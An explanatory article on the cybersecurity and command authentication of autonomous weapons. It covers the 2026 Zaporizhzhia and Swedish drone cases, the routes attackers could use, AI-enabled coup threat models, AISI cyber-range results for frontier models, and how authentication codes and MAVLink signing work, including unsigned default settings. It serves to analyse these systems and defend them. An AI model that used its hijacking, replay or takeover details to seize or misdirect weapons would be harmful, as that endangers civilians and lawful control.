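# Cybersecurity and command authentication of autonomous weapon systems

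## What autonomous weapons are and what taking one over means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armies have used simple kinds for decades, such as missiles that home in on enemy radar and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer kinds carry cameras and a small computer running software trained to recognise vehicles, buildings or other objects. The software, the stored mission and any incoming orders determine what the weapon does, so a person who can change one of these may be able to change what it attacks. Cybersecurity aims to keep that ability with the controller, the person or body lawfully entitled to command the weapon. One part of this is command authentication, in which the weapon checks that an order is genuine, unaltered and current.

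### Which weapons count

The definition above is close to the US Department of Defense's, which says an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and say that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, among others, share it. The US definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In 2026 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a similar definition for lethal autonomous weapons, adding that the weapon must be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

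Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad because it includes even landmines. They consider an older British definition too narrow. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition does little harm in a discussion of security, where the difficulties begin with weapons that carry a computer. A landmine with a mechanical fuse fits the definition but has nothing to hack.

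Remotely piloted drones and self-guiding weapons both fall outside the definition. A person flies a remotely piloted drone and decides what it attacks. A self-guiding weapon steers itself, but only to a target that a person has already picked. Most machine vision in the war in Ukraine has worked this way. The operator chooses a target and the software locks on to it for the final approach, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains. A drone that does nearly all its own flying also falls outside the definition if a person decides what it attacks. In April 2026 the company Applied Intuition UK tested a swarm of eight vehicles. According to Janes, AI would control the swarm in a real operation while people decided on any use of lethal force.

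Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on its settings. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes a drone system whose separable modules let users run it at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. If a setting determines whether a human must approve an action, an intruder who can change the settings might remove that requirement.

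### Two cases from 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian investigators believe software on board had chosen the drone's final target. Meduza relays a reconstruction in which an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the drone, as it approaches, picks out an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that this drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching its target. The Norwegian news agency NTB, in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), reports that it crashed into a wall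 and that the debris killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

The evidence is physical, though it comes from one side in the war. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer module that costs a few hundred dollars, inside such drones. A missing antenna rules out control by radio, but a drone without one could still be controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it, a method both sides in Ukraine use, or could simply fly to fixed coordinates. The code is stronger evidence than the missing antenna, because experts who examined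 it said it showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Meduza notes that Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the Times article. The drone's choice was also narrow, since a person had picked the petrol station.

The flight was probably not isolated. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large numbers of Molniya drones with AI over the city. Ukraine dates the Russian tests there to May. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov.

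The Swedish case was a test-range demonstration in January 2026, at an event that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga. A small drone running Scaleout's software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with an explosive charge. Amir (2026) reported the strike for the technology site TechRadar in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* and pointed out that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, adds that people set the parameters, pressed the button to start, and kept a pilot on standby, though they did not need one. BAE's press release on the event does not mention the strike.

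Scaleout seems to describe the same demonstration from an engineering perspective, although it names a different airframe and lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as the target types. The computer was a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same product family as the modules in the Russian wreckage. It processed each camera image in about 30 milliseconds, and the position estimates settled to within one or two metres of the true location. Scaleout stresses that the drone can work without a connection, whereas InternetUA reports that the link was up throughout the exercise. Both can be right, because software that does not need a link can still run while one is open. But a test with the link up is weak evidence of how the drone would behave after losing it.

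Both cases have precedents in some respects. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, as InternetUA points out. A weapon can find a radar by its transmissions, but it has to recognise a parked vehicle or a propane tank by its appearance. Cheap computers now make that possible on small drones.

### The path of an order

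Suppose a commander wants a drone to attack armoured vehicles inside a marked area during the next hour. The order passes through five stages, and each gives an attacker a different opening.

1. **The commander** decides. Rules of authorisation lay down who may give which order, alone or together with others. An outsider can impersonate the commander, or bribe or threaten someone who holds the authority.
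2. **The control station**, usually a computer with an operator, turns the decision into data: the boundaries of the area, the types of target, the time limit. Malicious software there can alter the mission after the operator has entered it and leave the screen looking normal.
3. **The command link** carries the message by radio, satellite or cable. An outsider within reach of the signal can listen, drown it in noise (jamming), send a forged order, or record a genuine one and send it again later (replay).
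4. **The onboard computer** receives the order, checks that it is genuine if the designers have provided for that, and carries it out. An intruder can go after the software itself or feed false information to the sensors.
5. **The warhead** arms and fires on a signal from inside the weapon. Anyone who controls the computer that sends this signal may control the explosion too, unless a separate safety device stands in between.

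The fourth stage has grown the most. In Scaleout's design, the computer detects objects in the camera image, works out where they are, and scores each with a weighted formula. It then passes the highest-scoring target to the navigation software. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the target's last known position and keeps looking. Once the camera finds the target again, a control loop steers the drone towards it, correcting course 30 to 50 times a second. Someone who altered the weights in the scoring formula could change which vehicle the drone attacks without changing the flight controls or sending an order.

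Drones also receive data other than the commander's messages. Scaleout says that its platform can push new recognition models to one drone or a whole swarm "without manual intervention", and that drones share their detection records with each other and the ground station whenever a radio link is available. Neither the models nor the records are orders in the military sense, but both can affect what a drone attacks, so authenticating only the commander's messages leaves these two channels open.

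The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antenna, and so no radio link in flight. If the investigators are right that no operator was steering, the whole mission was loaded into the computer before launch. An attacker could have changed it only on the ground or by deceiving the camera.

### What an attacker can achieve, and from where

Security engineers commonly try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read its data. Integrity means that nobody can change its data or software without permission. Availability means that the system works when its controller needs it.

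Attacks on a weapon can have four outcomes, and they differ a great deal in difficulty and in consequence:

| Outcome | What happens | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | An outsider learns the mission, the video, the target types or the keys | Confidentiality |
| Disabling | The weapon crashes, stays on the ground or loses contact | Availability |
| Misdirecting | The weapon still serves its controller but acts on false information | Integrity |
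| Full takeover | The weapon acts on the orders of someone other than its controller | Integrity |

Reports of a "hacked" drone often don't specify whether the attacker read its data, disabled it, misdirected it or took it over. Jamming requires a strong enough transmitter but no knowledge of any secret, and it doesn't let the attacker choose where the weapon goes. To take over a weapon, the attacker must get it to accept orders, and to keep it for more than a moment must also stop the controller from countermanding them. Misdirection falls between disabling a weapon and taking it over. A false position signal that sends a drone into an empty field in effect disables it, while one that brings it down on a building the attacker chose has the same effect as a takeover for that one strike. Reading data can also lead to a worse attack. A thief can't command the weapon with a stolen video feed,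 but might be able to with a stolen key, the secret number that proves an order is genuine.

The Zaporizhzhia wreckage is an example of reading. The computer module was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the recognition code and view the stored terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course. Katola (2026) also reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the code was still readable. Knowing what a drone looks for presumably helps a defender hide or disguise it, but gives no control over the next drone. None of the reports suggests that Ukraine gained such control.

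Those investigators were near-siders, people who have physical possession of the weapon but no authorisation. A thief in a depot would also be a near-sider. An insider is an authorised user, such as an operator, a maintenance technician or the commander. A remote attacker has neither authorisation nor physical access and must work through radio signals, networks or the weapon's sensors. Each type of attacker requires different defences. Encrypting stored data would have hindered the near-siders in Zaporizhzhia, and a reliable check that incoming orders are genuine keeps out a remote forger. That check does little against an insider, whose orders are genuine. Authorisation rules restrain insiders, for example by requiring two people to approve a strike. A programmer at a supplier does not fit neatly into these categories, because they are authorised to write the weapon's software but not to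 command it. A remote group can also gain an insider by recruiting a technician.

### What autonomy changes

A remotely piloted drone must continuously receive commands and send back video. Jamming that link deprives the pilot of control, and an attacker can try to forge commands throughout the flight. An autonomous weapon can operate with only a few commands, or with none after launch. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no radio link that an enemy could jam or use to send forged commands. Zakharchenko reported that they may also have evaded early warning by conventional drone detectors.

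If a drone cannot receive forged orders, its controller cannot recall it either, and so cannot correct a mistake or act of sabotage that occurred before launch. InternetUA similarly writes that the Swedish drone's ability to select targets without a link makes it resistant to jamming, but more of a problem if it malfunctions while cut off.

Autonomy also moves work from people into software. Vignard wrote in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that "it is computer code that will make conventional weapon systems increasingly autonomous." A drone pilot weighs one target against another in their head, where malicious software cannot reach directly. The Swedish system does this with a formula, which runs after a trained recognition model and before navigation code, and any of the three may contain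 a flaw. Much of the code also comes from outside the armed forces because, as Vignard observes, private companies dominate AI development. More code gives engineers more to get right, but it need not make a weapon less secure, since careful engineering can separate the parts and limit what each may do.

The last change is the loss of the crew as a safeguard. Soldiers ordered to fire on their own barracks or on a crowd can refuse, and a pilot may notice that the vehicle on the screen is an ambulance. Crews are unreliable, because they also obey unlawful orders and misread screens, but an attacker has to plan for them. An autonomous weapon applies only the checks its designers built in. If the order passes those checks and the object matches the target description, the attack goes ahead. A supervisor with a working link can still step in, as the standby pilot in Sweden presumably could have.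 Without such a supervisor, an attack needs the cooperation only of people who can issue a valid order or alter the software. The argument that a few people could use such weapons to seize power is based on how small that group might be.

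## Could a few people turn autonomous weapons on their controllers?

Seizing a government usually takes many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, arrest ministers and hold off anyone who objects, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than human experts could reduce the number needed to a handful, or even one. They describe four ways to do this with military machines. A leader could have the machines built to obey only that leader, a developer could hide a loyalty in them, someone could build a private force in secret, or someone could hack the machines the state already owns.

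### The argument for a coup by hacking

The case for the hacking route comes down to five premises:

1. Armed forces replace many of their soldiers with autonomous machines, so a coup no longer needs the consent of those soldiers.
2. Many of the machines share the same flaws.
3. A small group has far better hacking ability than everyone else and uses it to find those flaws.
4. The group can exploit the flaws in many machines at about the same time, disabling some and taking control of others.
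5. The force this gives the group is enough to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

These premises describe a possible future. Forethought says that militaries in 2025 were already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that their weapons were too few and not autonomous enough for hacking to bring about a coup. It means machines that can fully replace a soldier, and the drones that Ukraine found in Zaporizhzhia are far from that. A Molniya may be able to pick out a propane tank and detonate, but it can't guard a radio station or arrest a minister. Plotters could use such drones to kill particular people, but would still need people to hold the ministries. The spread of cheap target selection in 2026 therefore supports the first premise less than it might seem to.

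The premise that many weapons will share flaws depends on a prediction about who will design them. If one AI developer pulls far ahead in military research, its models may design most of a country's autonomous systems and, if the work is rushed, may reuse the same techniques and software across all of them. A few vulnerabilities might then compromise most of the systems. Some sharing happens without such a monopoly, as with the Nvidia modules in the Russian and Swedish drones, but a shared module doesn't necessarily mean a shared flaw in the critical software.

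Forethought gives several reasons to expect hacking ability to become concentrated. Training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could put one developer well ahead of its rivals, and governments may merge projects for security reasons. Inside a leading project, a chief executive or senior official might demand exclusive access to models. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, the legislature opposes a president's programme, and the president uses exclusive hacking tools to disable some military machines and imposes martial law with the rest.

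That president is already the commander-in-chief, so he needs to hack the weapons only if they would otherwise not carry out his order, for instance because it requires other people's approval. Good authorisation rules therefore make hacking more attractive to people at the top. Forethought thinks that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely plotters, and many of them would be insiders for at least some of the systems they attacked.

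### Why a minority of the forces might be enough

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a few battalions could carry out a coup even though the rest of the army outguns them. Singh argues that hardly anyone in uniform wants to fight their own countrymen, so most soldiers want to be on whichever side wins, and what they do depends on what they expect the others to do. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and government buildings to make their victory look settled. If nobody contradicts them, each unit concludes that the others have gone along, and goes along too. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, as long as they did not know how many others agreed with them.

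This explanation is about people, and only part of it applies to machines. A robot keeps following its orders whatever is broadcast, unless its designers gave it some other rule. Davidson suggests on AXRP that 10% of the machines could suffice if the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. If that 90% keep obeying their lawful controller instead, the plotters face nine hostile machines for every one of their own and have to disable most of them.

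Designing weapons to go passive whenever their orders conflict makes them less likely to kill someone by mistake, but a force made up of such weapons would then offer no resistance to any machines that still act.

In an army that still has many soldiers, plotters might get further by hacking communications than by hacking weapons. Forethought imagines officers who break into an AI advice system that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. They would have to compromise one system rather than thousands of weapons, so strong security on every drone would not stop them. They would also directly target the expectations that Singh thinks decide the outcome.

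### When machines replace the people who could refuse

The researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, starting from why democracies avoid coups. Rival parties follow the rules because they expect to do better that way, and countries keep military leadership apart from politics. These arrangements rely on people in the police and the army who would not go along with an overthrow. AI could suddenly replace many of them. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that the situation is extremely unstable if all the equipment follows the same general.

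Shulman concludes that the machines would need to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to stop anyone from illegally changing how they do so. Without the second ability, a plotter whose order the machines refused could reprogram them and give it again. In security terms, the second ability means that a weapon accepts new software only from a lawful source and through a lawful procedure. Shulman proposes that rival political factions jointly audit the machines and that a large supermajority approve the principles they act on.

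It's hard to say in advance which orders are illegal. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president opposed the congress, the supreme court was sometimes divided, and the army ended up choosing a side. Someone would have to decide beforehand how a machine should respond in such a crisis, whereas officers used to decide at the time. Forethought raises the same difficulty and doubts that commanders will trust machines with such judgements. Resistance to reprogramming also has a drawback, because a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful changes from unlawful ones will resist repair too.

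Shulman thinks people rarely discuss this risk because it hardly applies to present systems, which fits Forethought's view of the weapons of 2025. He also doubts that countries could avoid the problem by keeping AI out of their armies. He told 80,000 Hours that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, a country whose security forces did not depend on AI would be close to disarmed.

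### Whether a capable weapon has to be hackable

The argument so far assumes that there are flaws to find, and the philosopher Michał Klincewicz has argued that there must be. His paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015) starts from a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin to give weapons an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and block the unlawful ones.

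To judge an attack, such software has to work out which facts matter. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and Klincewicz retells an illustration by Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The engineers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions, but it is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. Software that avoided both failures and could also tell a civilian from a disguised fighter would be enormously complex. Complex programs have more bugs, and attackers can use some bugs to make a program do what they want, so the software that would let a weapon act lawfully would also expose it to hijacking.

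Klincewicz argues that two requirements in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive conflict. The directive required weapons to be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks and to be protected against tampering. In his view, engineers who satisfy the first requirement make the second hard or impossible to meet.

The link between complexity and bugs is well supported, but the inference from bugs to takeover is weaker. An attacker has to reach a bug and then use it to take control rather than just crash the software. The part of a weapon that judges targets can be huge while the part that accepts orders stays small, and engineers who keep the two separate can prevent a fault in one from giving access to the other. The paper's historical examples are not clear cases of hijacking either. Militants in Iraq only recorded the camera feeds of American Predator drones, and Klincewicz gives hacking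 as just one of the possible explanations for the loss of an American RQ-170 stealth drone.

Armies can use autonomous weapons that haven't solved the frame problem. The Zaporizhzhia drones apparently had nothing like general reasoning. They don't refute Klincewicz's claim, which is about weapons that can judge what is lawful, because a drone that looks for propane tanks can't do that. But they do suggest that the first weapons available to hackers will be simpler than the ones he had in mind and less able to judge what is lawful.

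Armies could also remove the weapon's communication link. Klincewicz accepts that a weapon with no remote access would be difficult if not impossible to hijack, however many bugs it had. It might still need position data from outside. He compares it to an artillery shell that chooses its own target, and thinks it would suit only stable and predictable battlefields such as open desert or water. Russia seems not to have kept to such settings, since it sent drones without antennas into a city.

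His conclusion that nobody should deploy such weapons also depends on the assumption that hacked weapons would have significantly worse consequences than soldiers who break the laws of war. He says in a note that he takes this for granted and that it needs a more rigorous defence.

Even if every step holds, the argument only gives a reason to expect that somebody will eventually hijack a single weapon. A coup would require plotters to hijack or disable a large share of a country's machines within hours, and they might not be able to do that even if every machine has bugs.

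### Who has the knowledge

Forethought's argument depends on the plotters having a near-monopoly on hacking ability. Forethought says that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. Two other versions of the argument don't require a monopoly. In one, hacking ability spreads to smaller and less expert groups, which can then attempt a takeover. In the other, it spreads to citizens or rebels, who use it to disarm a ruler's machines.

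In Forethought's scenario, the plotters' success depends on how far their AI is ahead of the AI available to the people who defend the weapons. A defence ministry with access to the same model can search its own systems for flaws, using the source code and design documents. The plotters therefore need more than a lead over the general public. They must have a model that the military's security staff and suppliers lack, or else control those staff. A head of state or a developer with an unreleased model could conceivably do this, but it is hard to imagine anyone else doing so.

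Forethought therefore wants governments and developers to use the strongest hacking models to secure critical systems before autonomous weapons become widespread, with several people monitoring the models' use, and then to share the models more widely. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in 2026, when it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected companies access for defensive work. This helped those companies prepare, but it also let one private firm decide which companies got access.

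The appearance of Claude Mythos Preview also made the second version more pressing. If models like it become available to everyone, a few people with ordinary skills may be able to carry out an attack that once required a team of specialists. With the right timing, they would not need overwhelming force. For example, if a country's forces had already split between a president and a parliament, a group that disabled one side's machines for a few hours might decide the outcome without commanding any weapons.

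The spread of these models also helps those trying to stop the group. Defenders can run the same models on their own systems. A plotter also has to keep a set of flaws secret until the day of the coup. The more criminals, foreign intelligence services and researchers are searching, the more likely one of them is to use or report a flaw first, after which the military can repair it. A rival attacker could also disable the machines that the plotter had just seized. None of this helps if repairs take years to reach the weapons, so how quickly an army can update its fleet may matter as much as who finds a flaw first.

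Small groups might also want something other than a coup. In *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths*, Klincewicz (2018) asks what the weaker side in a conflict could do with hacked weapons. It could have them fire on civilians far from the war, attack their own base, or commit an apparent war crime that would be blamed on the owner. It could also announce that it controls them and make demands. He compares such strikes to the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which a small operation had very large political effects. An attacker could do any of these with a few weapons held briefly. As knowledge spreads, terrorism with hijacked weapons therefore probably becomes more likely well before coups do.

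**Revolt.** The third version is also in Klincewicz's 2018 paper. He expects autonomous weapons to reach oppressive regimes eventually, and notes that the machines will not refuse to fire on protesters. He writes that hackability "may be a welcome consequence" in that case, since it is likely to be the only way for a population to even the odds against a tyrant. He does not conclude that weapons should stay hackable. In every other case he considers, hackability could lead to disaster, and he wants treaties to keep such weapons from spreading.

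Rebels have an easier task than plotters in one respect, because they only need to stop the machines, and jamming may do that if the weapons depend on a communications link. A ruler who has dismissed most of the soldiers also has little to fall back on when the machines stop. But the ruler has more money, can probably get better AI models, and can repair a flaw once the rebels have used it. The claim that hacking would be the only way to resist seems too strong while the regime still needs people to run its economy, since they can strike. It becomes more plausible if, as Forethought fears, AI workers replace them.

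Foreign governments, terrorists and people planning a coup can exploit the same flaws that citizens can. A better way to keep one person from turning the weapons on the population is to divide control, so that large operations need approval from several people who are independent of each other. Forethought recommends this for autonomous weapons and suggests that courts might have a veto. It only works if a country sets it up before a tyrant takes power, which had not happened in the places Klincewicz is writing about.

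### How good AI has become at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has produced much of the best public evidence on this. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent must break into and move through without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and had completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

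The Last Ones was a weakly defended network in which the designers had planted the vulnerabilities. The institute then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public could not simply repeat the result with the released versions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the ranges, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

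The pace has increased as well. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This raised the estimated yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

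How quickly these abilities spread depends largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities and taking apart compiled programs, with five attempts per task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it trailed by nearly seven months. The corresponding gap for most of 2025 was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the cyber capability of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

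GLM-5.3, a newer model, had mixed results. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on a test of developing working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capability, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That estimate is a better guide to the overall gap than the CyberGym score, because a model can do well on one benchmark and lag on other tasks.

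Open-weight models also have fewer restraints. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Attacks with these models cost little. AISI puts a full attempt at a cyber range at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models it compared them to. Axios reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

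These figures fit the spread version better than the monopoly version, but they don't rule the monopoly out. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of six to seven months amounts to a factor of only about 2.4 to 2.8. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which Axios still treated as one of the leading American models in mid-August, never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. A lead of a few months can therefore decide whether a model succeeds against a particular target. During that time, a group could break into systems that almost nobody else could. A developer's staff may have longer, because they can use a model before its release.

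The same window gives defenders time to prepare, if they have access to the closed models and can get repairs out quickly. But publishing a repair can reveal the flaw before users are protected. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Weapon makers don't normally publish their source code, so an attacker would have less information to work from. If a weapon contains open-source components, though, a public fix could reveal a flaw in it long before the army installs the update.

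### What the hacking tests leave out

No public test has measured whether an AI model can take over a fleet of weapons, and a good score on a cyber range does not show that it can. The ranges are networks of ordinary computers, and in The Last Ones the agent starts with access to the network. As of July, the ranges also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They resemble the offices, control stations and suppliers around a weapon much more than the weapon itself. The results are therefore most informative about the control station, the second stage in the path of an order.

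Closed hardware is one reason for caution. A model looking for flaws in a browser can run the program, crash it and try again thousands of times. To do the same with a weapon, an attacker needs a copy of its software and often the special hardware it runs on. This secrecy delays attackers but does not make the weapon safe. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia got the recognition code from wreckage, and an insider at the manufacturer would not even need the wreckage.

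Radio range is another obstacle. An AI agent in a data centre cannot send a signal to a drone unless it controls a transmitter within range. A plotter would need transmitters wherever the weapons were, or would have to break into the control stations and use the army's transmitters. Breaking in looks more practical for a coup and is closer to what the AI models have shown they can do.

Plotters would also need to act on many weapons at once. A model that solves a range in 6 of 10 attempts impresses testers, who can reset the network after each failure, but plotters get only one attempt, and a failure may warn the defenders. If they had a 60% chance of breaking into each of five unrelated systems, they would succeed with all five about 8% of the time. Their chances would be much higher if all five systems shared a flaw, or if the reliability that the newest models showed on Zero Energy carried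 over to military systems. Nobody has published evidence that it does.

Secret keys may be the most important omission. A weapon that checks its orders properly will reject any message made without the right key, and being good at finding bugs doesn't help a model guess a long random number. But the model can look for a mistake in the code that checks the orders, or for the key on the computers where people store and use it. AI agents learned to break into that kind of computer during 2026.

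## How a weapon checks that a command is genuine

A drone's radio receiver picks up any signal on its frequency, whoever sent it. A genuine order and a forged one both reach the onboard computer as a string of bits. To tell them apart, the computer needs something in the message that only the controller could have produced.

### Why encryption does not prove origin

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With many common ciphers, however, a message can decrypt into a sensible order even if its sender didn't have the key. These ciphers use the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits and combine it with the message one bit at a time, so flipping a bit of the scrambled message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. If an order always has a map coordinate in the same position, an attacker who guesses the coordinate can change it to another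 without knowing the key, and the drone will decrypt a sensible order to go to the wrong place.

Replaying an encrypted order is even easier. An attacker who has seen what the order makes the drone do can resend it without decrypting it. Encryption with a public key is weaker evidence still that an order is genuine, because anyone can use a public key to encrypt.

Encryption doesn't hide everything about a message. *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Using Software Verification* (Alhawi, Mustafa and Cordeiro, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers analysed a drone's encrypted transmissions and worked out in real time whether its camera was pointing at a target. Encryption still keeps the mission and most of the video from an eavesdropper, but a weapon also needs proof of where its orders came from. Many modern systems use methods that provide secrecy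 and proof of origin at once.

### Authentication codes

The usual proof is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. It works like this:

1. Before the mission, the controller loads the same random key into the control station and the weapon.
2. The operator enters an order, such as "attack armoured vehicles in area 7 until 15:00". The station gives it a number one higher than the last order's, say 42.
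3. The station puts the key, the order and the number through a function that produces the tag. Changing any bit of the order or the number changes the tag unpredictably. Someone without the key can't compute the right tag, even after seeing thousands of earlier orders with theirs.
4. The station transmits the order, the number and the tag, but never the key.
5. The weapon computes its own tag from the order and number it received and its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, it discards the message.
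6. If they match, the weapon compares the number with the highest it has accepted so far. It obeys only if the new number is higher, and then stores that number.

An outsider can't forge an order because they can't produce its tag, and can't alter a genuine one because the old tag would no longer match. If an attacker replays order number 42, the weapon rejects it because it has already accepted that number, and changing the number to 43 would require a new tag. The weapon must check the tag before it stores the number. Otherwise a forger could send a message numbered one billion and make the weapon reject every genuine order after that.

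A tag doesn't help an order get through jamming, and anyone who steals the key can produce valid tags. If malicious software in the control station alters the mission before the station computes the tag, the weapon receives a false order with a valid tag.

Numbering orders does not stop an attacker from delaying one. The attacker might jam the weapon's receiver while recording order 42 from somewhere else, then transmit the recording an hour later. The weapon never received order 42, so the number still counts as new. To prevent this, orders need an expiry time that the tag also covers, and the weapon needs a reliable clock.

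### How MAVLink 2 signs messages

MAVLink is a protocol that many small drones and their ground stations use to exchange messages. Its second version added what the developers call signing. Strictly speaking this is an authentication code, because both ends hold the same key. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains, the sender adds 13 bytes to each message:

| Field | Length | Purpose |
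|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 8 bits | Identifies the channel, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | Counts units of 10 microseconds since 1 January 2015 |
| Signature | 48 bits | The tag |

To make the tag, the sender joins the 32-byte secret key to the message, the link ID and the timestamp, hashes the result with SHA-256, and keeps the first 48 bits of the 256-bit output. Cryptographers usually prefer a more elaborate construction, HMAC, because anyone who sees the full SHA-256 output for one message can compute a valid output for a longer one. Sending only 48 bits prevents this because it doesn't reveal the full output.

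The timestamp must increase with every message on a link, and the receiver discards any message whose timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on that link. Each link has its own sequence because the receiver could otherwise reject an order sent by slow radio if a newer one had already arrived by Wi-Fi. The receiver also discards any message with a timestamp more than a minute behind its own clock, so an attacker who has blocked and recorded an order has about a minute to deliver it.

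A 48-bit tag has about 281 trillion possible values. At 1,000 random guesses a second, an attacker would need about 8,900 years on average to forge one message. Some radio links carry only 9,600 bits a second, which is too slow for that many guesses, since 1,000 tags take up 48,000 bits. Sending 1,000 guesses a second to each of a thousand drones would reduce the average time to get one message accepted by any one drone to about nine years.

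An attacker who has recorded one signed message can guess the key offline, trying candidates on their own computers until one produces the right tag. This has no realistic chance of working against a key of 32 random bytes. But MAVLink also lets users derive the key from a typed string, and a short password might be guessed quickly. Against a stronger key, an attacker does better to steal it or look for a link with signing switched off.

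Unsigned MAVLink links are easy to find because signing is optional. PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones that supports MAVLink. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, it leaves signing off by default and then accepts all messages. Signing also requires a key. If nobody has loaded one, the drone accepts all messages even after an operator changes the setting, so the operator might wrongly believe that the link is secure.

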